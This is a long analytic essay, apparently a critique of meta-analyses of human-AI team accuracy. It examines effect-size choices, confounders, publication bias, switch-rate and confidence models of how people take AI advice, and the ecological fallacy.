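The meaning of the standard deviation in Hedges' g is unclear for an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as the spread of participants' average scores, and use the same formula for people, teams and the AI. But if every participant sees the same items with the same AI, the AI's score is identical for all of them and its standard deviation is zero. The supplement gives no separate rule for this case, so the values entered for each study would have to come from the public data and code.

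The choice could change the effect size a lot. Suppose team scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the team falls 4 points short of the AI. If the AI's standard deviation is also 10, g is −0.40. If it is zero and the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation drops to 7.1 and g becomes −0.57. If this were true of every study, the average loss of 0.54 would shrink to about 0.38 on the scale used for people, but it would still be a loss.

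This affects only comparisons with the AI, namely AI augmentation and the negative half of the synergy split. Their results vary much more than those for human augmentation. In the 249 comparisons where the AI was better, the variance of true effects (τ²) is 1.25 for synergy and 0.31 for human augmentation. Across the whole dataset, it is 4.25 for AI augmentation and 0.40 for human augmentation. Very small standard deviations would produce this scatter, but so would real variation in how good the AIs were. Either way, the 2.20 in the first table is a poor guide to how many extra decisions a team gets right.

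### Reducing the gap to a yes or no

The 2024 analysis records only whether the humans or the AI did better alone, not by how much. This matters most when their scores are close, because a few decisions can then determine which group a study falls into. In the spinal X-ray data, clinicians alone were right 227 times out of 288 and the AI 224 times. If the AI had been right two more times and the clinicians two fewer, the study would have moved into the group where the AI did better, with no change in how the team worked. It would then have been a striking exception to the pattern, with synergy of around 10 points.

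Several explanations also predict how synergy changes with the size of the lead. Under the fixed rule above, synergy is highest, at +5, when the partners are equally accurate. It falls to zero when the AI leads by about 7 points or the human leads by about 17, and is negative beyond that. The rule predicts positive synergy when a slightly better AI helps people and negative synergy when a much worse one does. Two group averages can't show this peak, and they depend heavily on how large a lead researchers happened to study.

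One of the journal's referees made a related prediction in 2023, arguing that when either partner dominates on average, working together is unlikely to improve average performance. The reply to the referee listed papers that had found synergy. But the prediction is about how far ahead the better partner is, so a variable that records only which partner is ahead can't test it.

The supplement's scatterplots show the size of the lead, but only whether the result was positive or negative. Fitting a straight line to synergy against H − A would also be inadequate, because the line would average over any peak in the middle. A more informative analysis would predict T from H and A together, allow for the errors in all three, and then calculate what the prediction implies for each baseline.

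## Could other differences between the studies explain it?

Experiments in which people outperform the AI probably differ from the rest in other ways. They may involve different tasks, data, participants or kinds of AI, and any of these differences could affect synergy. A feature that does affect synergy is a confounder if it is more common in one accuracy group than in the other. It can make relative accuracy seem to matter when it doesn't, or seem to matter more than it does.

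In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues tested relative accuracy and task type in separate regressions and adjusted neither for the other. AutoAnalysis also tests the two separately, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge there that separate regressions "cannot isolate their independent contributions".

### Features that go with synergy

The table shows the 2024 averages for the features most closely related to synergy. Subtracting human augmentation (T − H) from AI augmentation (T − A) gives H − A, so the last column estimates how far people outperformed the AI in each kind of experiment. The estimate is approximate because each average comes from a separate model with its own weights.

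| Feature | Effect sizes | Synergy | Human augmentation | AI augmentation | Implied H − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.43 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 | +0.55 |
| Numeric data | 24 | −1.08 | 0.84 | −1.05 | −1.89 |
| Images | 164 | +0.07 | 0.84 | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| Text | 96 | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.63 | +0.22 |
| Shallow models | 107 | −0.59 | 0.58 | −0.32 | −0.90 |
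| Deep learning models | 198 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 | −0.85 |
| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.71 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | +0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 | +0.24 |
| Published 2023 | 65 | +0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 | −0.14 |

(Shallow models are simpler ones, such as logistic regression or decision trees. A further 65 effect sizes come from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which researchers simulate the AI.)

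The four rows with the lowest synergy (numeric data, shallow models, 2020 and 2021) are also the four in which the AI had the largest lead. Relative accuracy varies along with other features of the experiments, so the synergy averages alone can't show whether relative accuracy or another feature is responsible for the low synergy.

Human augmentation, the gain over people working alone, was the same with numeric data as with images, and almost the same with shallow models as with deep ones. Synergy was much lower with numeric data and shallow models because the AI set a higher baseline. This suggests that data type and model depth are related to synergy largely through relative accuracy, so they would be poor rival explanations for the split.

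The differences between years are the oddest, because AI improved between 2020 and 2022 but its lead over people in these experiments disappeared. Unless this is chance, researchers must have chosen different tasks, models or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that synergy may have risen because researchers paid more attention to designing studies that elicit it.

### How much could one feature explain?

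Neither the 2024 paper nor its supplement breaks these features down by whether the human or the AI was more accurate, but the totals limit how much any one feature could explain.

If only task type mattered, creation tasks would average +0.19 and decision tasks −0.27 regardless of whether people or the AI were more accurate. The two accuracy groups would then differ only if they contained different proportions of creation and decision tasks. The gap between them would be largest if all 34 creation results were among the 121 in which people were better. That group would then average −0.14 and the other −0.27, a gap of 0.13, compared with the actual gap of 1.00.

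The same calculation for other features gives these upper limits:

| Feature | Largest possible gap in synergy | Largest possible gap in human augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision or creation task | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Same or different people with and without AI | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Kind of AI | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Type of data | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Year of publication | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Form of the answer (yes or no, category, number, open response) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
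| **Observed gap between accuracy groups** | **1.00** | **0.34** |

Even with far more extreme sorting than is likely, no single feature could produce half of the synergy gap. Participants' expertise could produce none of it, because average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

These limits are rough because they are based on counting every effect size equally, which the meta-analysis does not do. Several features together could also explain more than any one of them. A larger worry is that nobody coded some important feature, such as whether people had information that the AI lacked. Having that information could make people more accurate than the AI and also help them catch its mistakes.

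Two other results make the coded features a less likely explanation. The pattern appears in the scatterplots from Section 2, which cover only decision tasks, so a difference between decision and creation tasks can't explain it there. It also appears within the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, although that experiment compared text (hotel reviews) with images (bird photographs).

### A weaker case for human augmentation

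Other differences between the studies could much more easily explain the finding that people gain more over unaided work when the AI is better than they are. The observed gap is only 0.34, and type of data alone could produce a gap of 0.35 if all the text and video tasks were in the group where people were better and all the image tasks were in the other. The real split can't be that extreme, because people beat the AI on the bird photographs, for example. But people gained about twice as much from the AI with images (0.84) as with text (0.41), so even a moderately uneven split would account for some of the gap.

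There is also little evidence in the first table that people gain more when the AI's lead is larger. With numeric data, the AI was 1.89 standard deviations ahead of people, and with images it was 0.15 ahead, but people gained 0.84 in both cases. With shallow models the AI was 0.90 ahead and with deep ones it was level, and the gains were 0.58 and 0.60. These comparisons are between broad groups of studies and have their own confounders, but a strong effect of relative accuracy on human augmentation would probably show up in at least one of them.

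The same finding in AutoAnalysis has a similar problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found there that the AI's advantage over people was concentrated in decision tasks rather than creation tasks (p < 0.001). Experiments in which generative AI far outperforms people are therefore more likely to involve decisions, and people might gain more on those tasks for other reasons. For instance, a person can adopt a correct diagnosis with one click but has to work to turn a good AI draft into a better essay.

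Other characteristics in that dataset were also associated with human augmentation. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants (p < 0.001). People gained more when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002) and when they and the AI divided the work (p = 0.005). In 2024, none of these three characteristics was significantly related to human augmentation. The change could reflect the difference between generative and older AI, the larger dataset, or a different mix of experiments.

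### Feedback and learning

The original analysis didn't record whether participants received feedback on the correct answers. Berger and colleagues recorded it in their reanalysis, first released in December 2025 and since revised as *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

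Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The model's estimate of the difference is 0.34 (Section 3). Its Bayes factor of 2.36 is weak evidence, because it means the data were only a little over twice as probable if feedback was related to synergy as if it wasn't.

The relation was stronger where the AI also explained its output. In those experiments the difference was 0.60 (95% interval 0 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21. Without explanations the Bayes factor was 0.59, slightly favouring no relation. Berger and colleagues think this suggests that explanations help only when people can check them against the right answer. This is sensible, but only 24 effect sizes come from experiments that combined explanations with feedback.

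Feedback could contribute to the split by relative accuracy if it was more common in experiments where people were the better partner, but only to a limited extent. If all 98 feedback results were among the 121 in which people were better, a difference of 0.34 would produce a gap of about 0.28.

A model that includes both feedback and relative accuracy would be more informative, and Berger and colleagues appear to have fitted one. One of the 12 versions mentioned in Section 3 probably adjusts for who performed better alone, because the supplement to the 2024 paper lists that among its 12 moderators. The paper doesn't report how much of the difference between the accuracy groups remained after adjusting for feedback. Because each version added only one moderator, none adjusted for feedback, task, data and kind of AI together.

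Feedback has confounders too. None of the studies randomly assigned it, so the evidence is correlational, and Berger and colleagues call it "by no means definitive". The researchers who gave feedback may also have been the ones trying hardest to produce synergy. In the Nature Human Behaviour review file, the 2024 authors gave a referee five papers as examples of synergy, and four of them are on Berger and colleagues' list of papers with feedback. One of these, *You Complete Me*, is about teams whose members have complementary expertise, so feedback may not be the main reason its teams did well.

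The new coding also shows that all 370 effect sizes come from artificial settings in which people had only one task, and 332 come from a single session. Features the experiments share can't explain differences between them, but they do limit how far the results apply to ordinary work. Other features varied and could be confounders. Participants could practise first in 155 cases. In 236 cases they saw the AI's output while making their decision, and in 114 they answered alone first.

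### Which experiments enter the analysis

Only about 9% of the effect sizes in AutoAnalysis come from experiments that tested the AI alone, which is necessary for estimating synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest. For example, researchers who report the AI's own score may be more interested in whether the person adds anything, and may choose tasks where this is in doubt. A simple check would be to compare human augmentation between the two groups. A large difference would be a reason not to generalise from experiments that tested the AI alone to those that didn't.

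Researchers also choose which people to pair with which AI on which task. If they favour tasks where AI can perform well, as the journal's third referee said they do, that choice lowers the overall average but doesn't by itself create a difference between the two accuracy groups.

Selective publication could produce this pattern only if it depended on how well the team did as well as on who was more accurate. This could happen because people's failure to benefit from an AI less accurate than they are is unsurprising and may go unpublished, while their failure to match a more accurate AI is puzzling enough to publish. The published experiments with a weaker AI would then be mostly successes.

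Suppose that experiments with a weaker AI had no synergy on average, with half finding a gain of 0.7 and half a loss of 0.7. If all of the gains but only half of the losses were published, the published average would be +0.23. About four in five of the losses would have to be unpublished to produce the observed +0.46. Publication bias that severe seems unlikely, but milder bias could explain a good part of the apparent benefit of working with a weaker AI.

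## Why might it matter which partner is more accurate?

Unless the pattern is just a by-product of other differences between studies, it should come from how people use advice. Much of it follows from counting the items on which the person and the AI disagree, because the AI's answer can raise or lower the person's score mainly on those items.

### Counting disagreements

Take a task where every answer is either right or wrong. Let u be the percentage of items that only the AI gets right, and v the percentage that only the human gets right. Items that both get right add equally to H and A, so

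A − H = u − v.

Now suppose the person's final answer is always one of the two. Compared with working alone, they gain when they drop a wrong answer for the AI's right one and lose when they drop a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Call the share of the u items on which they switch the helpful switch rate, a, and the share of the v items on which they switch the harmful switch rate, b. Then

T = H + a·u − b·v.

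Subtracting A gives the comparison with the AI:

T − A = (1 − b)·v − (1 − a)·u.

The first term is the AI's errors that the person avoids, and the second is the good advice that the person rejects. The condition for synergy depends on which partner is better:

- If the human is more accurate, synergy requires a·u > b·v.
- If the AI is more accurate, synergy requires (1 − b)·v > (1 − a)·u.

Campagner and colleagues generalize this accounting. They sort decisions into eight patterns by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are each right. They then derive conditions for synergy from how often each partner's answer corrects the other's error.

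### The same switch rates, opposite results

Suppose people switch on half of the items where only the AI is right (a = 0.5) and on a fifth of those where only they are right (b = 0.2). The table applies these rates to two mirror-image experiments.

| | AI more accurate | Human more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| H and A | 70 and 80 | 80 and 70 |
| Only the AI right (u) | 20 | 10 |
| Only the human right (v) | 10 | 20 |
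| Gained by helpful switches (a·u) | +10 | +5 |
| Lost by harmful switches (b·v) | −2 | −4 |
| T | 78 | 81 |
| Synergy | −2 | +1 |

People respond to right and wrong advice in exactly the same way in both experiments, yet the team beats the better partner when the person is more accurate and falls short of it when the AI is. This happens because people lean towards their own answers, which reduces the team's accuracy only a little when those answers are usually right, but a lot when the AI's usually are.

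For any such mirror-image pair, synergy is higher in the human-better experiment by the lead times (1 − a − b), which here is 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. The difference disappears if a + b = 1 and reverses if a + b is greater than 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the team would gain 1 point when the AI is ahead and lose 2 when the human is. People probably leaned towards their own answers in most of the 2024 experiments, because they nearly always made the final decision.

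The example also shows how a common measure of reliance can mislead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. That share is 40% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. A researcher might conclude that people sensibly relied less on the weaker AI, when only the mix of disagreements had changed.

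In real experiments, people seem to accept good advice less often than in the example. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The AI alone was right on 21% of items, and the human alone on 13%.

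With these averages, the formula puts the team 4.5 points above people alone and 3.5 points below the AI. (The paper's separate estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a gain of about 3 points over people alone, so the formula is only approximate when applied to averages.) If u and v were swapped and people kept the same habits, synergy would be +0.2. Typical switch rates therefore explain why teams fall short of a better AI, but not the clear gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 when people were better.

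### Why some selectivity is necessary

If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, a and b are the same number, c, and the formula becomes

T = (1 − c)·H + c·A.

Suppose the human follows the AI at rate a when only the AI is right, and at rate b when only the human is right. If a equals b, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the two partners' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the better partner. The team can therefore outperform both partners only if a is greater than b. When the partners are equally accurate, any gap between a and b is enough, but when either partner is ahead, the gap must be larger. For example, suppose the more accurate partner is the only one right in 20% of cases, and the less accurate partner is the only one right in 10%. If b is 0.2, a must exceed 0.4 when the human is more accurate and 0.6 when the AI is.

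Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a team can't be more accurate than both partners if its error on each type of case is a weighted average of theirs and the weights never change. This holds for errors of any size, such as how far a doctor's grade for a disease is from the true one. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and others that synergy is also generally impossible for rules that consider only the partners' overall accuracy.

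Schoeffer and colleagues examine a more extreme case, in which people can't tell right advice from wrong at all. If an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and these people accept a random 70% of its answers, they score only 58%, and no acceptance rate would take them above 70%. People with equal switch rates do better than this because their own answers still contain information. They already agree with right advice more often than with wrong advice, so they accept it more often overall.

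Gains may also come from sources other than selectivity, because the formula leaves out two of the eight patterns. In one pattern, the team solves an item that both partners first got wrong, which might happen if disagreement or an explanation makes people look harder. In the mirror example, neither partner is right on 10% of items, and solving three in ten of those would raise the first team's accuracy from 78% to 81% and turn its loss into synergy. In the other pattern, people abandon an answer that both partners had right, which lowers the team's accuracy.

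On some tasks, a team can easily reach an answer that neither partner proposed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that this can happen when there are more than two options. When the answer is a number, a compromise can be more accurate than either partner's estimate. For example, if a house is worth $350,000, and a person values it at $300,000 and the AI at $400,000, their average is exactly right. Hemmer and colleagues call gains from such new answers "collaborative" and gains from following the more accurate partner on each item "inherent".

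*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses the distinction to set a stricter standard than synergy. The team must beat a hypothetical judge who always picks the better of the two answers. That judge would score 90 in both halves of the mirror example. People can at best match the judge if they only choose between the two answers, but they can do better by combining numerical estimates.

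### Do more accurate people know when to trust the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that when people are more accurate than the AI overall, they are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, the gap between the switch rates a and b would be wider in experiments where people are the more accurate partner. This is plausible because someone who can tell one bird from another can check the AI's answer against the photograph, which is harder to do with hotel reviews if you are nearly guessing yourself.

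The hypothesis could explain the 2024 pattern. But the mirror example produces the same signs with no difference in judgment, so the pattern could also occur if the hypothesis were false.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats accuracy separately from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. A person can be high in one and low in the other. Experts, for example, may make few mistakes but be sure of the ones they make, which would lead them to reject good advice when they need it.

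Vaccaro and colleagues' example of hotel reviews and bird photographs, described in Section 2, offers the hypothesis some support. The published scores don't include u and v, but these can be estimated by assuming that human and AI errors are independent.

| | H | A | Estimated u | Estimated v | T if a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 | Actual T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 33 | 15 | 68 | 69 |
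| Bird photographs | 81 | 73 | 14 | 22 | 84 | 90 |

The switch rates from the mirror example almost exactly reproduce the result for hotel reviews, but the accuracy they give for the bird team is 6 points too low. Under the independence assumption, no single pair of switch rates fits both results. Reaching 90% on the birds would require far more selective switching, with something like a = 0.8 and b = 0.1.

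A fixed habit does not seem to be the whole explanation in this case, but the evidence is only suggestive. The errors may not have been independent, and extra effort could have contributed. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of item, which may have been more useful for birds than for reviews.

### When both partners make the same mistakes

H and A determine the difference between u and v, but the size of each also depends on how much the partners' errors overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this overlap by the errors' covariance, which is how much more often both partners are wrong on the same item than they would be by chance. Each extra percentage point of shared errors lowers u and v by one point each.

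The next table changes only the overlap and keeps the other values from the first half of the mirror example (H = 70, A = 80, a = 0.5, b = 0.2).

| Items both get wrong | u | v | T | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (every AI error is also a human error) | 10 | 0 | 75 | −5 |
| 10% (the mirror example) | 20 | 10 | 78 | −2 |
| 6% (independent errors) | 24 | 14 | 79.2 | −0.8 |
| 0% (no shared errors) | 30 | 20 | 81 | +1 |

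The photograph experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (Section 1) appears to be a real example of this. The two AIs were equally accurate, but v was 6.4% for one and 24.8% for the other. If a were 0.7 and b were 0.2 in both groups, the formula would give about 75 and 85, which were the teams' actual scores. The 10-point difference between the teams could therefore arise even if people used the two AIs in the same way.

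When people and recent AI systems disagree, the AI is often the one that is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that u, the share of items only the AI gets right, was substantially larger than v, the share only people get right, on most of its datasets. These included GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The main exception was Hidden Agenda, where people and the AI disagreed on 60% of items and almost never made the same mistake. If u is four times v and people abandon a fifth of their own right answers when the AI is wrong, they have to accept more than 80% of the AI's good corrections to achieve synergy.

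### How large a lead can a team afford?

The formula for T can also be written as a weighted average plus a bonus:

T = (1 − m)·H + m·A + bonus,

where m is the average of a and b, and the bonus is half of (a − b)·(u + v). The mirror example gives T = 0.65H + 0.35A + 4.5, which is close to the made-up rule in Section 3. The bonus comes from selectivity and disagreement together, and is zero if either is missing.

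If switch rates and total disagreement stay the same, synergy is highest when the partners are equally accurate, at 4.5 points in the example. It falls to zero when the AI leads by about 7 points or the human leads by about 13. With the average switch rates in *Beyond AI advice*, those limits are about 3 and 9 points. Fixed switch rates would therefore produce losses when either partner is far enough ahead, but a smaller lead is enough when the AI is the better partner. The 2024 split could arise simply because most human leads in the data were below the human limit and most AI leads were above the AI limit.

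Donahue and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming fixed switch rates. They show that a team beats both partners only if

(gap in average error) × (average weight on the worse partner) < covariance between that weight and the worse partner's relative advantage.

The right-hand side measures selectivity, and it is large when the team gives the worse partner more weight on the cases that partner handles relatively well. In one of their examples, doctors misjudge the severity of a disease by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm by 0.5. The doctors get a weight of 0.25 on one type of patient and 0.75 on the other, so the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the doctors' errors on the two types are 1.0 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the covariance is 0.10 and the team does slightly worse than the algorithm. If the doctors' errors are instead 1.15 and 0.35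 and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, the averages stay the same but the covariance rises to 0.175, and the team does better than either partner alone.

A large accuracy gap makes synergy harder whichever partner is more accurate. But if people give their own judgment most of the weight, the gap is a bigger obstacle when the AI is more accurate, because the team then relies mostly on its less accurate member. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, synergy is impossible if one partner is at least as accurate as the other on every type of case.

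### Confidence and similar ability

Research on pairs of people suggests a limit that doesn't depend on who makes the final decision. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to judge which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When partners disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. The researchers estimated each person's and each pair's sensitivity, meaning how sharply their judgments improved as the target became easier to see.

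The model that best fitted the results assumes that partners tell each other only how confident they are, and combine those confidences. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

The numerator adds up the useful information from each person, and the √2 accounts for their combined random errors. A very weak partner adds little information but as much noise as a strong one, so the pair beats its better member only if the weaker one is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times as sensitive. Two equal partners are 41% more sensitive together than either is alone, while adding a partner who is only 0.3 times as sensitive makes the pair 8% less sensitive than its better member. On a two-choice task of fixed difficulty, someone who is right 90% of the time would gain from a partner who is right more than about 70% of the time, and lose from a worse one.

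Pairs with similar sensitivities beat their better member. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display on some trials, and the advantage disappeared. In most cases where the ratio of their sensitivities was below 0.4, the pair did worse than its better member. Pairs who could exchange only their choices, without talking, gained nothing, even though they learned the right answer after each trial.

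It is uncertain how well this model applies to human-AI teams, because a confidence score on a screen is a poor substitute for a conversation and most human-AI experiments give the human the final say. If the model applies, losses should appear at the same ratio whether the human or the AI is more accurate.

A different kind of misjudgment can produce losses only when the AI is the more accurate partner. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two partly overlap, and so count the shared part twice. When the overlap is at most half on the model's scale, adding the AI helps the person however weak the AI is, but the team becomes less accurate than the AI alone once the AI is far enough ahead. If the person and the AI start with no other information and the overlap is exactly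 half, this happens when the AI's evidence is about 1.6 times as precise as the person's. This is the same pattern of gains and losses as in 2024. With more overlap, a weak AI also makes people less accurate than they were alone, so losses can occur whichever partner is more accurate.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) extends the idea to classification and finds that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate.

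### What an ideal decision-maker could gain

The models above describe imperfect use of advice. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse than the better partner, because they could always ignore the other one. For such a decision-maker, relative accuracy affects only how much they can gain from using both.

Guo and colleagues measure this by comparing a baseline with a benchmark. The baseline is the better of H and A, and the benchmark is the highest expected score from choosing between the two answers with the information available. They split any shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong items.

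In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was consistently better than people, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline, and even perfect use of the AI's advice would have produced little synergy. In an experiment by Bansal and others on law-school admission questions, the researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, and the benchmark was well above the baseline. The teams achieved synergy, but only a small part of what was possible. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

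*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), also replaces people's judgment about how to use AI advice with a near-ideal rule. The researchers collected about 29,000 classifications of noisy images from 145 people, none of whom saw the AI's answers. A statistical model then combined these classifications with the outputs of image-recognition systems. A human–machine pair beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines only when the human and the machine were similarly accurate.

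Error correlation determined how close in accuracy a human and a machine had to be to outperform two humans or two machines. The estimated correlation was about 0.33 between a human and a machine, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. The model predicts that if the human-machine correlation were zero, the mixed pair could outperform them despite a larger, but still limited, accuracy gap. Two humans or two machines are harder to beat than one of either, so mixed pairs outside the narrow range of accuracy gaps did not necessarily do worse than their better member.

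### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations agree about large AI leads, where none of them predicts much synergy. They differ most when the human is far ahead.

| Explanation | Human far ahead | Roughly equal | AI far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed switch rates, leaning towards one's own answer | Loss | Gain | Loss, at a smaller lead |
| More accurate people know when to trust the AI | Gain | Not specified | Loss |
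| Sharing confidence (Bahrami and colleagues) | Loss | Gain | Loss |
| Correlation neglect, overlap of half or less | Gain | Gain | Loss |
| Correlation neglect, greater but incomplete overlap | Loss | Gain | Loss |
| Ideal use of advice (Guo and colleagues) | Little or no gain | Largest gain | Little or no gain |

An analysis that accounts for the size of the lead, like the one suggested at the end of Section 3, would show whether gains shrink and turn into losses as the human's lead grows. That pattern would count against the simple version of the trust hypothesis and against correlation neglect with little overlap.

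Several explanations would still fit the shape alone, so the next step is to measure a, b, u and v. Sequential experiments already record the answers needed. Under the trust hypothesis, the gap between a and b should be wider where people are more accurate than the AI. Both should fall if people merely become less willing to follow a weaker AI, and neither should change if their habits are fixed.

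Item difficulty complicates comparisons of switch rates between people. The items that a skilled person gets wrong tend to be hard, and it may also be hard to recognise that the AI is right on them. Skilled people's a could therefore be lower than other people's even if they are better judges of advice on any given item. A fair comparison would be between people of different skill who made the same mistake on the same item and saw the same advice.

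## Can a relation between studies tell us about individual people?

The explanations in Section 5 are about how people treat advice, but the 2024 finding compares whole experiments. Averages from different studies can't show on their own which individuals will benefit most from AI. Among the people within each study, the relation between accuracy and benefit could be weaker than it is between studies, or absent, or reversed. So the finding alone doesn't justify giving a hospital's AI to its most accurate radiologists, for example, on the assumption that they will benefit most.

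### Robinson and the 1930 census

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson distinguished two kinds of correlation. An individual correlation is between characteristics of people, such as being born abroad and being illiterate. An ecological correlation is between characteristics of groups, such as a state's share of foreign-born residents and its share of illiterate residents. Sociologists at the time often had figures only for areas and used ecological correlations in place of individual ones.

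Robinson calculated both kinds from the 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The two kinds of correlation have the same sign but very different sizes for race, and they have opposite signs for birthplace. Foreign-born people were about three times as likely to be illiterate as native-born people (9.9% against 3.1%), yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mainly in regions where the native-born population was unusually literate.

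Percentages for areas can't show how two traits are related among individuals, because many individual patterns produce the same percentages. Suppose 10% of a region's residents are foreign-born and 10% are illiterate. The foreign-born and illiterate residents could be the same people, or two groups with nobody in common.

Robinson also gave a formula that links the levels:

ecological correlation = k₁ × (individual correlation) − k₂ × (average correlation within areas)

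The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly the two characteristics cluster by area. The ecological and individual correlations can be equal only if the correlation within areas is at least as large as the one in the whole population. Robinson thought this almost never happens and concluded that ecological correlations are not valid substitutes for individual ones.

Some of the rise from 0.203 to 0.946 comes from averaging. A correlation measures how tightly points cluster around a line, and averaging over millions of people removes most of the individual scatter. Meta-regression estimates slopes, which averaging doesn't automatically increase. But a slope can still change sign between levels, as the correlation for birthplace did.

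The term "ecological fallacy" dates from 1958, according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*. By then social scientists were turning away from data on areas. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* attributes this partly to Robinson's paper and partly to the spread of mass surveys, which gave researchers data on individuals. Medical statisticians usually call the problem ecological bias or aggregation bias.

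### A worked example

The problem arises in meta-regression when the predictor is an average over a study's participants. H, the average accuracy of unaided people, is such a predictor, since each participant has their own accuracy. Year of publication does not cause the problem because each study has only one.

Suppose three experiments have two participants each, and the AI scores 75% in all of them. (The numbers are invented.)

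| Study | Person's unaided accuracy | Gain from the AI | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +4 | 64 |
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | +7 | 77 |
| 2 | 80 | +3 | 83 |
| 3 | 80 | +10 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | +6 | 96 |

A meta-analyst working from published averages would see only three data points. The average unaided accuracies are 65, 75 and 85, and the corresponding average gains are 2, 5 and 8. The gain rises by 3 points for every 10 points of accuracy, so the across-study slope is +0.3. It looks as if more accurate people gain more from the AI.

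In each of the three studies, though, the participant who scores 10 points higher unaided gains 4 points less than the other, so the within-study slope is −0.4.

Having the raw data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Fitting one line through all six people, ignoring which study they were in, gives a slope of about +0.11. This describes neither the relation between studies nor the relation within them, because it is a weighted average of those two slopes. About 73% of the variation in unaided accuracy is between studies and 27% is within them, and 0.73 × 0.3 + 0.27 × (−0.4) = 0.11.

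Sorting the participants into two groups is no better. The three people who are more accurate than the AI gain 6.3 points on average, and the three who are less accurate gain 3.7. But study 1 has only less accurate people and study 3 has only more accurate people, so most of this comparison is between studies. In study 2, the only study with one of each, the less accurate person gains more. *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (2025) warns about the same problem in medicine, where a trial that recruits only one subgroup can influence the comparison between subgroups without providing any direct evidence about it.

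The signs in this example are arbitrary. In the 2024 data, people gained more over unaided work in experiments where the AI outperformed them, so the across-study relation for that measure had the opposite sign. That doesn't show that less accurate people gained more within those experiments, just as the +0.3 in this example doesn't show the opposite.

### When the two slopes agree

In the example, each study has its own line relating a person's accuracy to their gain. The lines are parallel but at different heights. For someone who is 75% accurate, the line for study 1 gives a gain of −2, the line for study 2 gives +5, and the line for study 3 gives +12. The height rises by 7 points for every 10 points of average accuracy, a slope of 0.7, and

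across-study slope = within-study slope + slope of the heights

0.3 = −0.4 + 0.7.

The two slopes are equal when the last term is zero. This requires that a person of given accuracy could expect the same gain in any of the studies, or at least that differences in that gain are unrelated to the studies' average accuracy. The example does not meet this condition, because a person who scores 70% unaided gains nothing in study 1 and 7 points in study 2. Something about study 2, such as a clearer interface or an AI whose mistakes are easier to spot, helps people use the AI, and study 2 also happens to have more accurate participants.

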